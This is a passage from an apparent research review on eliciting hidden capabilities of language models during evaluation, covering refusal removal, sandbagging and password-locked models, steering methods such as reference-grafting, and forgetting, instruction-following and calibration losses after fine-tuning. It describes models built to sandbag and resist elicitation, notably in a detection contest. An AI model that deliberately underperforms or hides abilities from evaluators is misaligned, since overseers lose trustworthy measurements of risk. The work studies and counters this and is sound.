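A refusal usually counts as a wrong answer, so evaluators may have to train a model to stop refusing before they can measure its capabilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one set of open-ended biology questions because it would not answer. After further training, it scored higher than human experts. Scores across the paper's biology tests improved partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it gained new skill, so the scores after training do not show what the released model already knew.

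The two studies that trained models against refusals got very different results. In one, Taylor and colleagues used SFT. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the sandbagging models did not reveal their hidden abilities, and scores on most of the other tests dropped significantly, especially on tasks that involved tools. Varying the learning rate across a 25-fold range produced no significant gains, and mixing in the models' own answers to ordinary questions made no noticeable difference. Earlier studies had unlocked models this way, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training examples much closer to the test questions.

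Wallace and colleagues used RL and also brought refusals close to zero. They report that, with mild tuning of the training settings, gpt-oss kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA.

The difference most likely comes from the training method. In SFT, all the models were trained to imitate the same fixed set of answers, whatever their own style. In RL, gpt-oss learned from answers it had written itself, which tends to change a model less. It had also been through a great deal of RL before release, and Wallace and colleagues used the same training system, so the new training was similar to what it had already been through.

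But other differences could also matter. Wallace and colleagues tuned their settings partly to preserve capabilities, while the contest team was mainly trying to expose sandbagging and had 80 person-hours for all its work involving training. The tests also differed. GPQA consists of self-contained questions, while the worst damage in the British study was on longer tasks with tools. Baobab improved on self-contained questions but got worse at the longer tasks, so a stable GPQA score doesn't show that gpt-oss would have done as well as before on everything else. To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers would have to train the same model both ways and give both versions the same tests.

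### Eliciting without changing the weights

If the damage comes from changing the weights, one solution is to elicit the capability without changing them. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering. Steering directly changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as it processes text. The researchers tested these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a more resistant kind made with circuit-breaking, a training method that diverts the activations when the model would otherwise use the hidden ability.

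Hofstätter and colleagues tested ways to elicit capabilities hidden in password-locked and circuit-broken models. On multiple-choice questions, prompting elicited the hidden capability in both kinds of model, but activation steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to help, but the researchers still recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

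Prompting was much less reliable in Taylor and colleagues' contest, where Cedar improved less with new prompts than some of the honest models did. Its builders had noticed that a few worked examples in the prompt could elicit the hidden ability from earlier versions, so they trained Cedar with many different prompts. Whether better prompts can safely replace fine-tuning therefore depends on how well someone has hidden the ability.

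Steering may have failed because of how the researchers did it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried another form. They recorded a model's activations when it answered honestly and when it held back, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, v. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount along such a direction. Reference-grafting instead sets the activation to the value it has, on average, when the model is honest:

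new h = h − (h · v)v + t\*v,

where h is the original activation, v has length 1, and t\* is the honest value. The second term removes whatever h had along v, and the third puts in t\*. Everything at right angles to v stays the same.

In one small Qwen model, the value along the direction v was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers raised this value from −28, accuracy hardly changed until around +31, where it jumped. Setting the value to zero recovered only 26% of the accuracy gap, because zero is below that threshold. Adding a fixed amount can fail for the same reason if the value stays below the threshold.

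Reference-grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, matching fine-tuning on each one. It did not reduce accuracy when the password was given. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a third. It failed on circuit-broken models because they divert the activations again in later layers.

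Methods that leave the weights unchanged can still have side effects. Reference-grafting worked best when it changed activations in only a few carefully chosen layers. When it changed them in all the candidate layers of Llama-3-8B, most of the benefit disappeared, apparently because the intervention disturbed too much of the model's processing. On programming tasks, three models built for code recovered their hidden ability and still wrote fluently, but recovery was less reliable in a general reasoning model, and its writing suffered. The big advantage is that any damage ends when the evaluator stops changing the activations.

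The comparison with fine-tuning is also not quite fair, because reference-grafting needs examples of the model being honest. Le and colleagues got these from the password-locked models by using the password, which the fine-tuning experiments deliberately withheld. An evaluator who had the password wouldn't need grafting. The method would be more useful if an evaluator could get honest examples from some harmless task. Le and colleagues found that a direction from school science questions also worked on other subjects, and that two to five pairs of examples were enough to find it. However, a direction from a model told to underperform did not work on one fine-tuned to do so, so an evaluator would need some idea of how the sandbagging arose.

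In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instead switched off some of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. They measured which heads tended to be active together when the model answered MMLU questions honestly, and which of those connections weakened when a prompt told it to answer wrongly. They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections, at the last token before the answer.

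This recovered some of the suppressed performance in all four models tested, though the amount varied, and it did better than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. Accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points, so the side effects on those questions were small. But this method also requires a prompt that makes the model answer honestly, and in this experiment an evaluator could have measured the full ability with that prompt alone.

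### The shortage of retention tests

Few of these studies tested retention broadly. Greenblatt and colleagues ran about 4,000 training runs but judged elicitation by accuracy on the tasks they had locked. The checks on reference-grafting and on switching off heads mostly measured accuracy on the same kind of question, or fluency when writing code. A model could pass all these checks and still have become badly overconfident or worse at following detailed instructions.

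The elicitation experiments tested whether a method could bring out a hidden ability, and a model that reaches the ceiling can't have lost much that the test requires. But in most of the successful experiments, the demonstrations came from the same set of problems as the test, so further training would tend to repair any forgetting that mattered. The results are therefore weaker evidence about evaluations in which the demonstrations are easier than the test or leave out some of the skills it needs.

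A few of Taylor and colleagues' results come close to a retention test. After training a model on one task, they ran the best checkpoint on their other tasks. For an unmodified Llama with 8 billion parameters, most scores changed little, and training on a single programming demonstration raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard by about 10 points. This suggests that training on one demonstration needn't do much harm, at least to the abilities these tests measure.

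The contest rules also required the honest models to stay within five points of the originals on every test the first team included for them. That comparison showed the losses in Baobab and Maple, so the team left capture-the-flag out of the tests for those two models.

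## How much general knowledge is lost, and whether it is erased or only harder to reach

Estimates of how much general knowledge a model loses in fine-tuning range from almost none to nearly everything the test could detect. The worst losses in the early research came from experiments that trained fairly small models on one unrelated task after another. Released models usually lose much less.

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on five writing tasks in sequence, including simplifying text and composing headlines. The tasks had little to do with exam questions, but LLaMA-7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, and BLOOMZ-7.1B's fell from 33.1% to 25.6%. MMLU questions have four options, so both models ended up at about the 25% expected from guessing.

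A model can score at chance, about 25%, either because it has forgotten the facts or because it still knows them but has stopped treating the prompt as an exam question and picks letters more or less at random.

### Counting individual answers

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models with the versions they came from, using 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. They looked at each question separately, because remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They counted a change from right to wrong as forgetting, and a change from wrong to right as backward transfer.

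A model can forget a lot while its average score stays the same. Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, but 15 answers go from right to wrong and 15 others go from wrong to right. The model has lost more than a fifth of the answers it used to get right. Something similar happened to Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which Alibaba's Qwen team made by continuing to pretrain a general model on code. About 7.6% of its answers got worse and 6.2% got better, so the average changed little.

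Some of these changes are just luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. If its accuracy is a, it then gets (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. In the example, that is 0.30/3 = 0.10, so the model knew 60 answers and guessed another 10 correctly. From the measured forgetting they subtract

(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) · (1 − accuracy after),

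which is the share of lucky answers multiplied by the later error rate. In the example this is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, so forgetting of 15% becomes 12%.

This correction can be too small because it treats the 10 lucky answers as no more likely than any others to be wrong the second time. If the model still doesn't know them and guesses again, it will miss 7.5 of them on average, not 3. But a model may well repeat its earlier guess, which would produce fewer changes. Results for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, give a rough idea of how much noise remains. Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training left it largely unchanged, yet its corrected figures were 1.3% for forgetting and 1.4% for backward transfer. Differences of about a point therefore mean little, and the noise is probably greater for smaller models, which guess more often.

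The table gives the corrected figures as a percentage of all questions, averaged over subjects. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest figure among the models in the group.

| Further training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning (turning a pretrained model into an assistant) | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
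| Reasoning training of a pretrained model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

Elicitation fine-tuning most resembles training an assistant model to reason with a small dataset. In that setting, no model lost the correct answers to more than 7.7% of the questions. That is still a fair amount, because the model with the 7.7% loss answered about 62% of the questions correctly before training, so it lost roughly one in eight of its correct answers.

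The losses also varied by subject. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B no longer correctly answered 25.3% of the questions in a category called "Culture", compared with 7.6% in the liberal arts and 5.9% in science and technology. The culture category contains just two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending movies, so the high figure is weak evidence of how much general cultural knowledge was lost.

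Several of the largest losses were partly failures to answer in the required form. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which lost 21.4%, often ignored the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Two models trained to reason about code, which lost 14.9% and 17.7%, often put their answers inside Python code, where the scoring program could miss them. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may count knowledge as lost when the model still has it but the test failed to elicit it.

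### What makes the loss larger

The evidence on model size is mixed. In Luo, Yang and colleagues' experiments, larger models lost more. BLOOMZ-1.1B dropped by only about 3 points on MMLU, but it started at 27.2%, so it had almost nothing to lose. Harmon and colleagues generally found the opposite. After instruction tuning, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters failed about 17% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, while one with 32 billion parameters failed only about 9%. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources. Joshi and colleagues repeated their experiments on a model with 14 billion parameters and found that it could also forget catastrophically, but that suitable training settings largely prevented this. Evaluators therefore can't assume that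 a large model won't forget.

Models also tend to forget more when the new data is very different from the old. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, measured one aspect of this difference by checking whether the correct token at each position in a sample of old text appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. They then trained copies of Pythia-410M on three kinds of new text.

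| New data | Share of old text with rare or missing tokens | Increase in loss on old text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. An increase of 0.657 means that this probability fell by about half on average, and an increase of 0.043 means a fall of about 4%. The same ranking held for two other models. The token count predicts only the order, because code and Korean have similar shares but very different losses. The learning rates and the samples of old text also varied somewhat between runs. Elicitation data is usually in a language the model already knows well, so this kind of damage should be fairly small.

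Very long pretraining can make a model more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same instruction tuning to versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. Before tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterward, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on school science questions. The researchers did not see this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but it might appear with longer pretraining.

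To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to the models with longer pretraining. A simplified linear network shows how this can happen. Such a network learns features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss after noise by roughly

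(2dγ² − σ) · σ,

where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. The feature improves the predictions, which lowers the loss by σ², but noise can now corrupt it, which raises the loss by 2dγ²σ. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but a feature of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Pretraining therefore helps until the remaining features are so weak that the noise costs more than they add.

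Later work suggests that the learning rate is part of the cause. Developers usually reduce it toward the end of pretraining, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that this improves the pretrained model's scores but makes it harder to adapt. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that models forget more the longer they are pretrained, and investigated whether the falling learning rate makes the loss "sharper", meaning it rises more steeply when the weights change. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a way to reduce the problem during pretraining. However, the learning rate is probably not the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues reduced it to zero in all of their small models, and the ones with longer pretraining were still more fragile.

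This complicates comparisons between models. Elicitation fine-tuning may damage two models to different degrees even if they had the same scores beforehand, and the one with the longer pretraining may then look less capable than it is.

### Overwriting or a misread task

The two main explanations for forgetting are that training overwrites the weights that stored the knowledge, as in the two-weight network described earlier, and that the knowledge survives but the model misidentifies the task in the prompt. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed the second explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), arguing that a model implicitly infers what kind of task it faces and that fine-tuning skews this inference. Palit, Draye and colleagues cite that paper in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) as evidence that a different prompt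 can restore a lost ability.

Rewording the prompt is a useful way to test whether knowledge is erased or only harder to reach, because the two explanations predict different results. When a model fine-tuned on code gets a history question, its score is roughly the chance that it treats the prompt as a history question multiplied by the chance that it then answers correctly.

| | Treats it as history | Right answer if so | Score | Best possible score with another prompt |
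|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.80 | 76% | 80% |
| After, task misread | 0.40 | 0.80 | 32% | 80% |
| After, facts overwritten | 0.95 | 0.34 | 32% | 34% |

Fine-tuning lowers the score to 32% in both cases. If the model is misreading the task, adding a few worked history questions to the prompt could restore most of the lost points. If training has overwritten the facts, no rewording of the prompt can raise it above 34%.

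Harmon and colleagues saw a similar recovery with the Qwen coding models. When asked questions in a plain chat format, the models seemed to have forgotten a lot. A model might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which made its answer hard to find. The models seemed to have forgotten much less when the prompt included worked examples, so most of the apparent loss in the chat format was not a loss of facts.

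Joshi and colleagues' results also suggest that the models may still have had the knowledge but were worse at producing a usable answer. Most of the decline in the models' earlier abilities came from tests that required them to write something, such as code or a solution to a mathematics problem. Scores on other tests fell less. This evidence isn't conclusive, because writing a working program also requires more skill than choosing among four answers.

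### Bringing knowledge back with brief retraining

Researchers can also check whether knowledge has survived by briefly retraining the model on some of the old material and testing it on the rest. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, did this with facts about invented people, so they knew exactly which facts the model had seen and when.

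They first pretrained a model on short statements about 100,000 people, giving details such as each person's birthday, university and employer. Next, they trained it to answer questions about the same people, which taught it how to use the facts but added no new ones. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

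To see whether the facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from various points in this last stage. They trained each copy once through half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored close to zero. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% in copies from the end of the stage. The last stage had barely affected the facts, but it had disrupted the model's ability to answer questions with them. They call this *spurious forgetting*.

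The setting was unusually favorable to recovery, because all the facts had the same simple form and the retraining used half of a large set of questions. An evaluator who wants to restore medical knowledge may not have training data that matches the test so closely. Still, Zheng and colleagues also saw fast recovery in a real assistant. Training Llama 2 on 10 examples lowered its score on a safety test from 100% to zero, and training it on 10 refusals brought the score back to about 99%. The model probably had not forgotten how to refuse and then learned it again from so few examples.

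Palit and colleagues found that some knowledge can return without retraining on old material. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts overlapped with those of group B but not group A. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as the same training continued, and then slowly declined without recovering again. The fine-tuning data never included group A, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse.

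The researchers traced this to a shift that affects all the old facts at once. In their simplified model, each fact's internal representation has a part that it shares with every other fact and a part of its own. If α is the strength of the shared part, learning the new facts moves every old representation at a rate of about

−α · (average error on the new facts).

When the new answers all come from one region of the vocabulary, their errors push in the same direction and shift all the old representations together toward that region. The new answers then outrank the correct answers about group A, but most of those correct answers still rank first among the alternatives from their own region. The shift reverses once the model has learned the new facts. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts build up and cause the lasting decline. When the new people's facts overlapped with both groups,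 the model lost old knowledge slowly and steadily, with no sudden collapse.

### When the loss becomes permanent

Temporary forgetting usually happens much faster than permanent forgetting. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained models on an artificial language with known grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the rules. The models soon stopped writing with the missing rules. But when a text used those rules, the models could still interpret them and use them to predict what came next, and they lost this ability only after far more training. The researchers found a similar delay in a model pretrained on text in two languages and fine-tuned on one.

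Lowering the learning rate delays the decay of a model's internal representations more than it delays the change in its behavior. In the artificial language, the time before a model stopped using the missing rules was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time before its internal representations decayed was proportional to 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, the model would take 10 times as long to stop using the rules, and its representations would take 100 times as long to decay. For the same visible change in behavior, a lower learning rate should therefore do less lasting damage.

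Real models can go through both stages too. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on instructions for up to 10 passes through the data. They then tried to undo the effect at different points by training the model once on ordinary web text. They chose passages the original model already predicted well, so that the text would restore its familiarity with web writing without teaching it much. After the first few passes of instruction tuning, the restored model did at least as well as the original on MMLU and school science questions. After the later passes, it scored noticeably lower than the original, even though it predicted web text as well as ever.

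Zhang and colleagues conclude that the early loss is a change in the style of text the model expects and that the later loss is real forgetting. The evidence for the early stage is stronger, because if a score recovers after retraining, the knowledge must have survived, unless the retraining taught it again. A score that stays low may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that one pass through web text was the wrong way to recover it.

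Han and colleagues found damage that doesn't clearly fit either explanation. In a language model's final layer, each token has a set of weights, called an output embedding, that helps determine its probability. If a token never appears in the new data, every training step pushes its probability down slightly. These pushes are always in the same direction, and Adam, a common training algorithm, enlarges them into full-sized updates. The model might therefore keep a fact but become less likely to produce the words that express it.

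When the researchers trained models on Korean, freezing the most affected output embeddings removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of their six settings. Trying to repair the embeddings after training removed less than 5%, so the damage was hard to undo. However, this result applies mainly when the new data lacks much of the old vocabulary. With ordinary English instructions, freezing all the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting in the two models with separate input and output embeddings. English demonstrations of a task are probably much more like these English instructions than the Korean data.

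### What this means for an evaluator

Knowledge that comes back with a better prompt or a little retraining is still a latent capability. If the score doesn't reflect it, the evaluation has failed to elicit it. This is a second elicitation failure; the first was that the starting model did not show its ability by default.

The starting model still has the knowledge whether training erased it from the fine-tuned copy or only made it harder to reach, so the score underestimates the starting model in both cases. If the knowledge is only harder to reach, the evaluator may be able to recover it from the fine-tuned model with a different prompt. Otherwise, the evaluator has to return to the starting model or an earlier checkpoint and train differently.

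Evaluators can often tell whether knowledge is erased or only harder to reach by asking the original and fine-tuned models about facts that the target task needs, first with the usual prompt and then with several others that include worked examples. If the fine-tuned model does worse with the usual prompt but catches up with another, the knowledge is still there, and the better prompt may also improve results on the main evaluation. If the gap remains with every prompt, evaluators can try brief retraining next. As in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the retraining questions must not contain the answers to the test questions, or the model could learn them again.

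After a short elicitation run at a low learning rate, most of the lost knowledge is probably still in the model. The sudden drops in these experiments were largely reversible, while lasting damage usually took much longer to develop. But the clearest evidence comes from invented biographies and an artificial language, and none of these studies tried to elicit a hidden ability. Palit and colleagues also found that slow, lasting damage can begin without a sudden drop as a warning.

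Retraining on web text to improve a model's recall of facts could also undo the elicitation, because the model might return to continuing documents instead of attempting the task. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided changing the fine-tuned weights by adding a small network that corrects the model's output. This brought general scores back to 93.4% of the original level and almost fully preserved the results of the fine-tuning. However, the method learned its corrections from labeled examples of general tasks, so it may have taught the models some of what they appeared to recover. After any such repair, the evaluator needs to rerun both the target test and the test of general knowledge.

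## Loss of instruction following and calibration

Fine-tuning can lower a model's test score even when it leaves the model's knowledge intact. The model may stop following the test's instructions, or become so confident in its answers that it no longer checks them.

### Checking instructions by program

The usual test of instruction following is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas or putting the whole response in JSON. The program doesn't check the quality of the response. The strictest score counts a prompt only if the model followed every instruction in it. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on this measure and followed 83.6% of the individual instructions.

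The program can also be wrong. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks break an exact text match. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compute a loose score. The program removes the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these, and accepts the response if any version passes. This raised GPT-4's score from 76.9% to 79.3%. But the loose score can also count wrong responses as correct, because a response that is slightly too long may pass after the program removes a line.

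### How a format slip becomes a wrong answer

A capability test has the same weakness, because a correct answer in the wrong format can get no credit. Suppose the grading program searches for a last line such as "Answer: C", and the model solves the problem but ends with "so the third option is correct". The program finds no answer and gives the response zero. If a model solves 80 of 100 problems both before and after fine-tuning, but the share of its correct solutions in the right format drops from 95% to 70%, its score falls from 76 to 56.

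Evaluators can measure this loss by having a person or another model read and regrade the responses. In the example, the second grader would find 80 correct solutions each time. But a lenient grader also makes mistakes. If it accepts any response containing the letter C, it will give credit to a model that considered C and rejected it, so it is best to grade the starting model and the fine-tuned model both ways and compare the differences.

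Lenient grading doesn't help when a model needs the correct format to complete the task. Oak, the sandbagging model, used the wrong field name in its requests to software tools and got no results, so there was no correct answer for a lenient grader to accept.

### Instruction following after narrow training

As described earlier, fine-tuning on mathematics can make models much worse at following rules about their answers, and training them to reason can have a similar effect. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that models scored lower on IFEval after developers turned them from ordinary assistants into reasoning models. Reasoning models train mostly on mathematics problems, but IFEval contains few of these, so the researchers built MathIF, a test of 420 mathematics problems. Each problem comes with one to three instructions that a program can check,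 such as answering in Chinese or including a certain word.

They then trained four models on mathematics themselves. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B followed all the instructions on 67 of the 420 problems. After SFT on another model's reasoning, it did so on only 33, although its average accuracy on mathematics rose from 13.6% to 23.1%. After RL without SFT, it did so on 44, and its accuracy rose to 28.4%. The other three models followed all the instructions on only about 40 problems before training, and none lost more than nine. These small losses may be partly due to chance. Models that start so low also have little to lose, so an assistant that follows instructions well could lose much more.

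Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning partly causes the loss of instruction following, because it puts a lot of text between the instruction and the final answer. They trained a small reasoning model with RL, using different limits on the length of its responses. The model followed all the instructions on 72 problems before training, on 80 after training with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, and on only 60 after training with a limit of about 8,000. However, the longer limit gave much better mathematics scores, 39.8% compared with 28.7%.

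Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning partly restored instruction following. The share of problems on which Qwen3-32B followed all the instructions rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model had been able to follow many of the instructions it ignored. However, the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. An evaluator who tries this should check that the gain in readable answers is larger than the loss in correct ones.

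### When demonstrations leave out the reasoning

SFT makes everything in a demonstration more probable, including where it starts and stops. If the demonstrations go straight to the answer, the model may learn to skip the reasoning it needs for harder problems.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, tested this on four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which normally write a separate block of reasoning before they answer. The researchers trained them with LoRA on chemistry questions whose demonstrations had an explanation and a final answer, but whose reasoning block was either missing or empty. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the training did not cover.

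| Model | Correct | Complete reasoning block | Correct when the block is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B before training | 96.5% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B, no block in training | 41.4% | 44.9% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 95.3% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, empty block in training | 79.5% | 60.2% | 98.4% |

Olmo's score fell 55 points to 41.4%. It completed its reasoning in only 44.9% of its responses, but 92.2% of those were correct, which accounts for its whole score. Almost all the other responses stopped partway through the reasoning, long before the length limit, so a higher limit would not have helped. The 92.2% may be slightly inflated if the model tended to finish the easier problems, but a loss of mathematical skill could explain only a small part of the drop.

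Qwen's results suggest that skipping the separate reasoning block does less harm than failing to finish it. Responses with complete reasoning contribute about 59 points of its score, and the others contribute about 20. About 22% of its responses had an empty block and 18% were unfinished. If all the unfinished responses scored zero, as Olmo's did, Qwen must have been right in more than 90% of the responses with an empty block. The demonstrations contained explanations, so the model may have moved its working into the answer. Working in the answer might not be enough on problems much harder than school mathematics.

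Qwen's accuracy on new chemistry questions, the subject of its training, rose from 28.9% to 54.1%, while the share of its responses with a complete reasoning block fell from 73% to zero. An evaluator who checked only the chemistry scores would have seen the improvement and missed the loss.

One remedy is to keep the empty block in the demonstrations but exclude it from the training loss, so that training doesn't make empty blocks more likely. This kept Qwen at 96.5% on GSM8K, although its chemistry score rose to only 42.8%. It worked less well for Olmo, which scored 64.8% on GSM8K. Filling the block with reasoning written by GPT-5-mini was even worse for Olmo, whose score fell to 21.1%, but did not harm Qwen. Taylor and colleagues had warned that another model's demonstrations might disrupt a reasoning model's own way of thinking, and something like that happened with Olmo at least.

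Even fine-tuning on demonstrations from the same dataset as the test can disrupt a model's reasoning. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the solutions that come with GSM8K, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Further training on such similar problems may not correct the loss, because a model can get better at imitating the dataset's style while getting worse at solving the problems. When the model was instead fine-tuned on correct solutions it had written itself, its accuracy rose to 94.6%.

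In an extreme case, the demonstration is a single token. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that training a model directly on decisions about whether to intervene made it better at deciding without reasoning but suppressed its reasoning. Changing the prompt to try to restore the reasoning lowered performance further.

Tool use is probably vulnerable for the same reason. If a model could search for a fact but every demonstration shows an answer from memory, SFT makes the model more likely to answer from memory. This may be why Baobab, one of the honest models in Taylor and colleagues' contest, got worse at the capture-the-flag test, which requires tools. But the cause may have been the deliberately strange writing style of its demonstrations.

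### Measuring calibration

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by looking up the probability it gave to its answer, asking it to state a percentage, or asking whether its answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In each case, the model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and computes

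ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) · | accuracy of group − average confidence of group |,

with the sum running over the groups. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 20 points, and so is the ECE. If it also gives 100 answers with 60% confidence and 60 are right, that group has no gap, and the ECE over all 200 answers is 10 points.

A low ECE doesn't mean the confidence is useful. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and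 guessing scores 0.5.

Formatting errors can distort both measures. If the grader can't parse a correct answer that the model gave with 95% confidence, it records a confident mistake. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported that calibration departed from the expected pattern for only one combination of model and dataset, which they attributed to badly formatted responses.

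### Why training can make a model overconfident

A model fine-tuned on demonstrations can learn to copy the demonstrator's confidence even when it is less accurate than the demonstrator. Suppose an expert writes demonstrations, states 95% confidence in each answer and is right 95% of the time. A model trained on them learns to write "95%" after its own answers. If it is right only 60% of the time, it is overconfident by 35 points. Evaluators often discard incorrect demonstrations, so the model may also never see an example of justified doubt. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that models may be overconfident because they imitate how humans express certainty.

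A right-or-wrong reward harms calibration for a different reason. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. If it gives A and B in those proportions, it is calibrated, but its average reward is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If it always answers A, it gets 0.60. RL therefore pushes the probability of A toward 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states in words, so it does nothing to correct overstated confidence.

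Reasoning can also hide a model's uncertainty. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* that once a model has reasoned its way to a conclusion, its final answer just copies that conclusion. The probability of the answer token is then close to 100% even if the reasoning was wrong.

### Calibration after SFT and RL

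OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) provided early and influential evidence that later training can damage calibration. Pretrained models' next-token probabilities are usually well calibrated, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* lists the GPT-4 report among several studies in which supervised fine-tuning and RL from human feedback made calibration significantly worse.

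Recent experiments start from assistants that are already overconfident, and their results look different. The table gives the ECE in points.

| Experiment | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaldiz and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, commonsense questions | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, content moderation | 17.3 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, average of seven tasks | 16.3 | 3.4 | 13.5 |

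SFT greatly improved calibration in both studies, but the training data was unusually well suited to that. Yaldiz and colleagues trained the model on only the correct option, which teaches it how often each option is right in similar cases. Xie and colleagues' data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. Elicitation fine-tuning more often uses long worked answers, which give the model no such practice. Training on bare options also has the drawback described above, because the resulting models answered without reasoning. In Yaldiz and colleagues' study, they were about 3 points less accurate on average than the models trained with RL.

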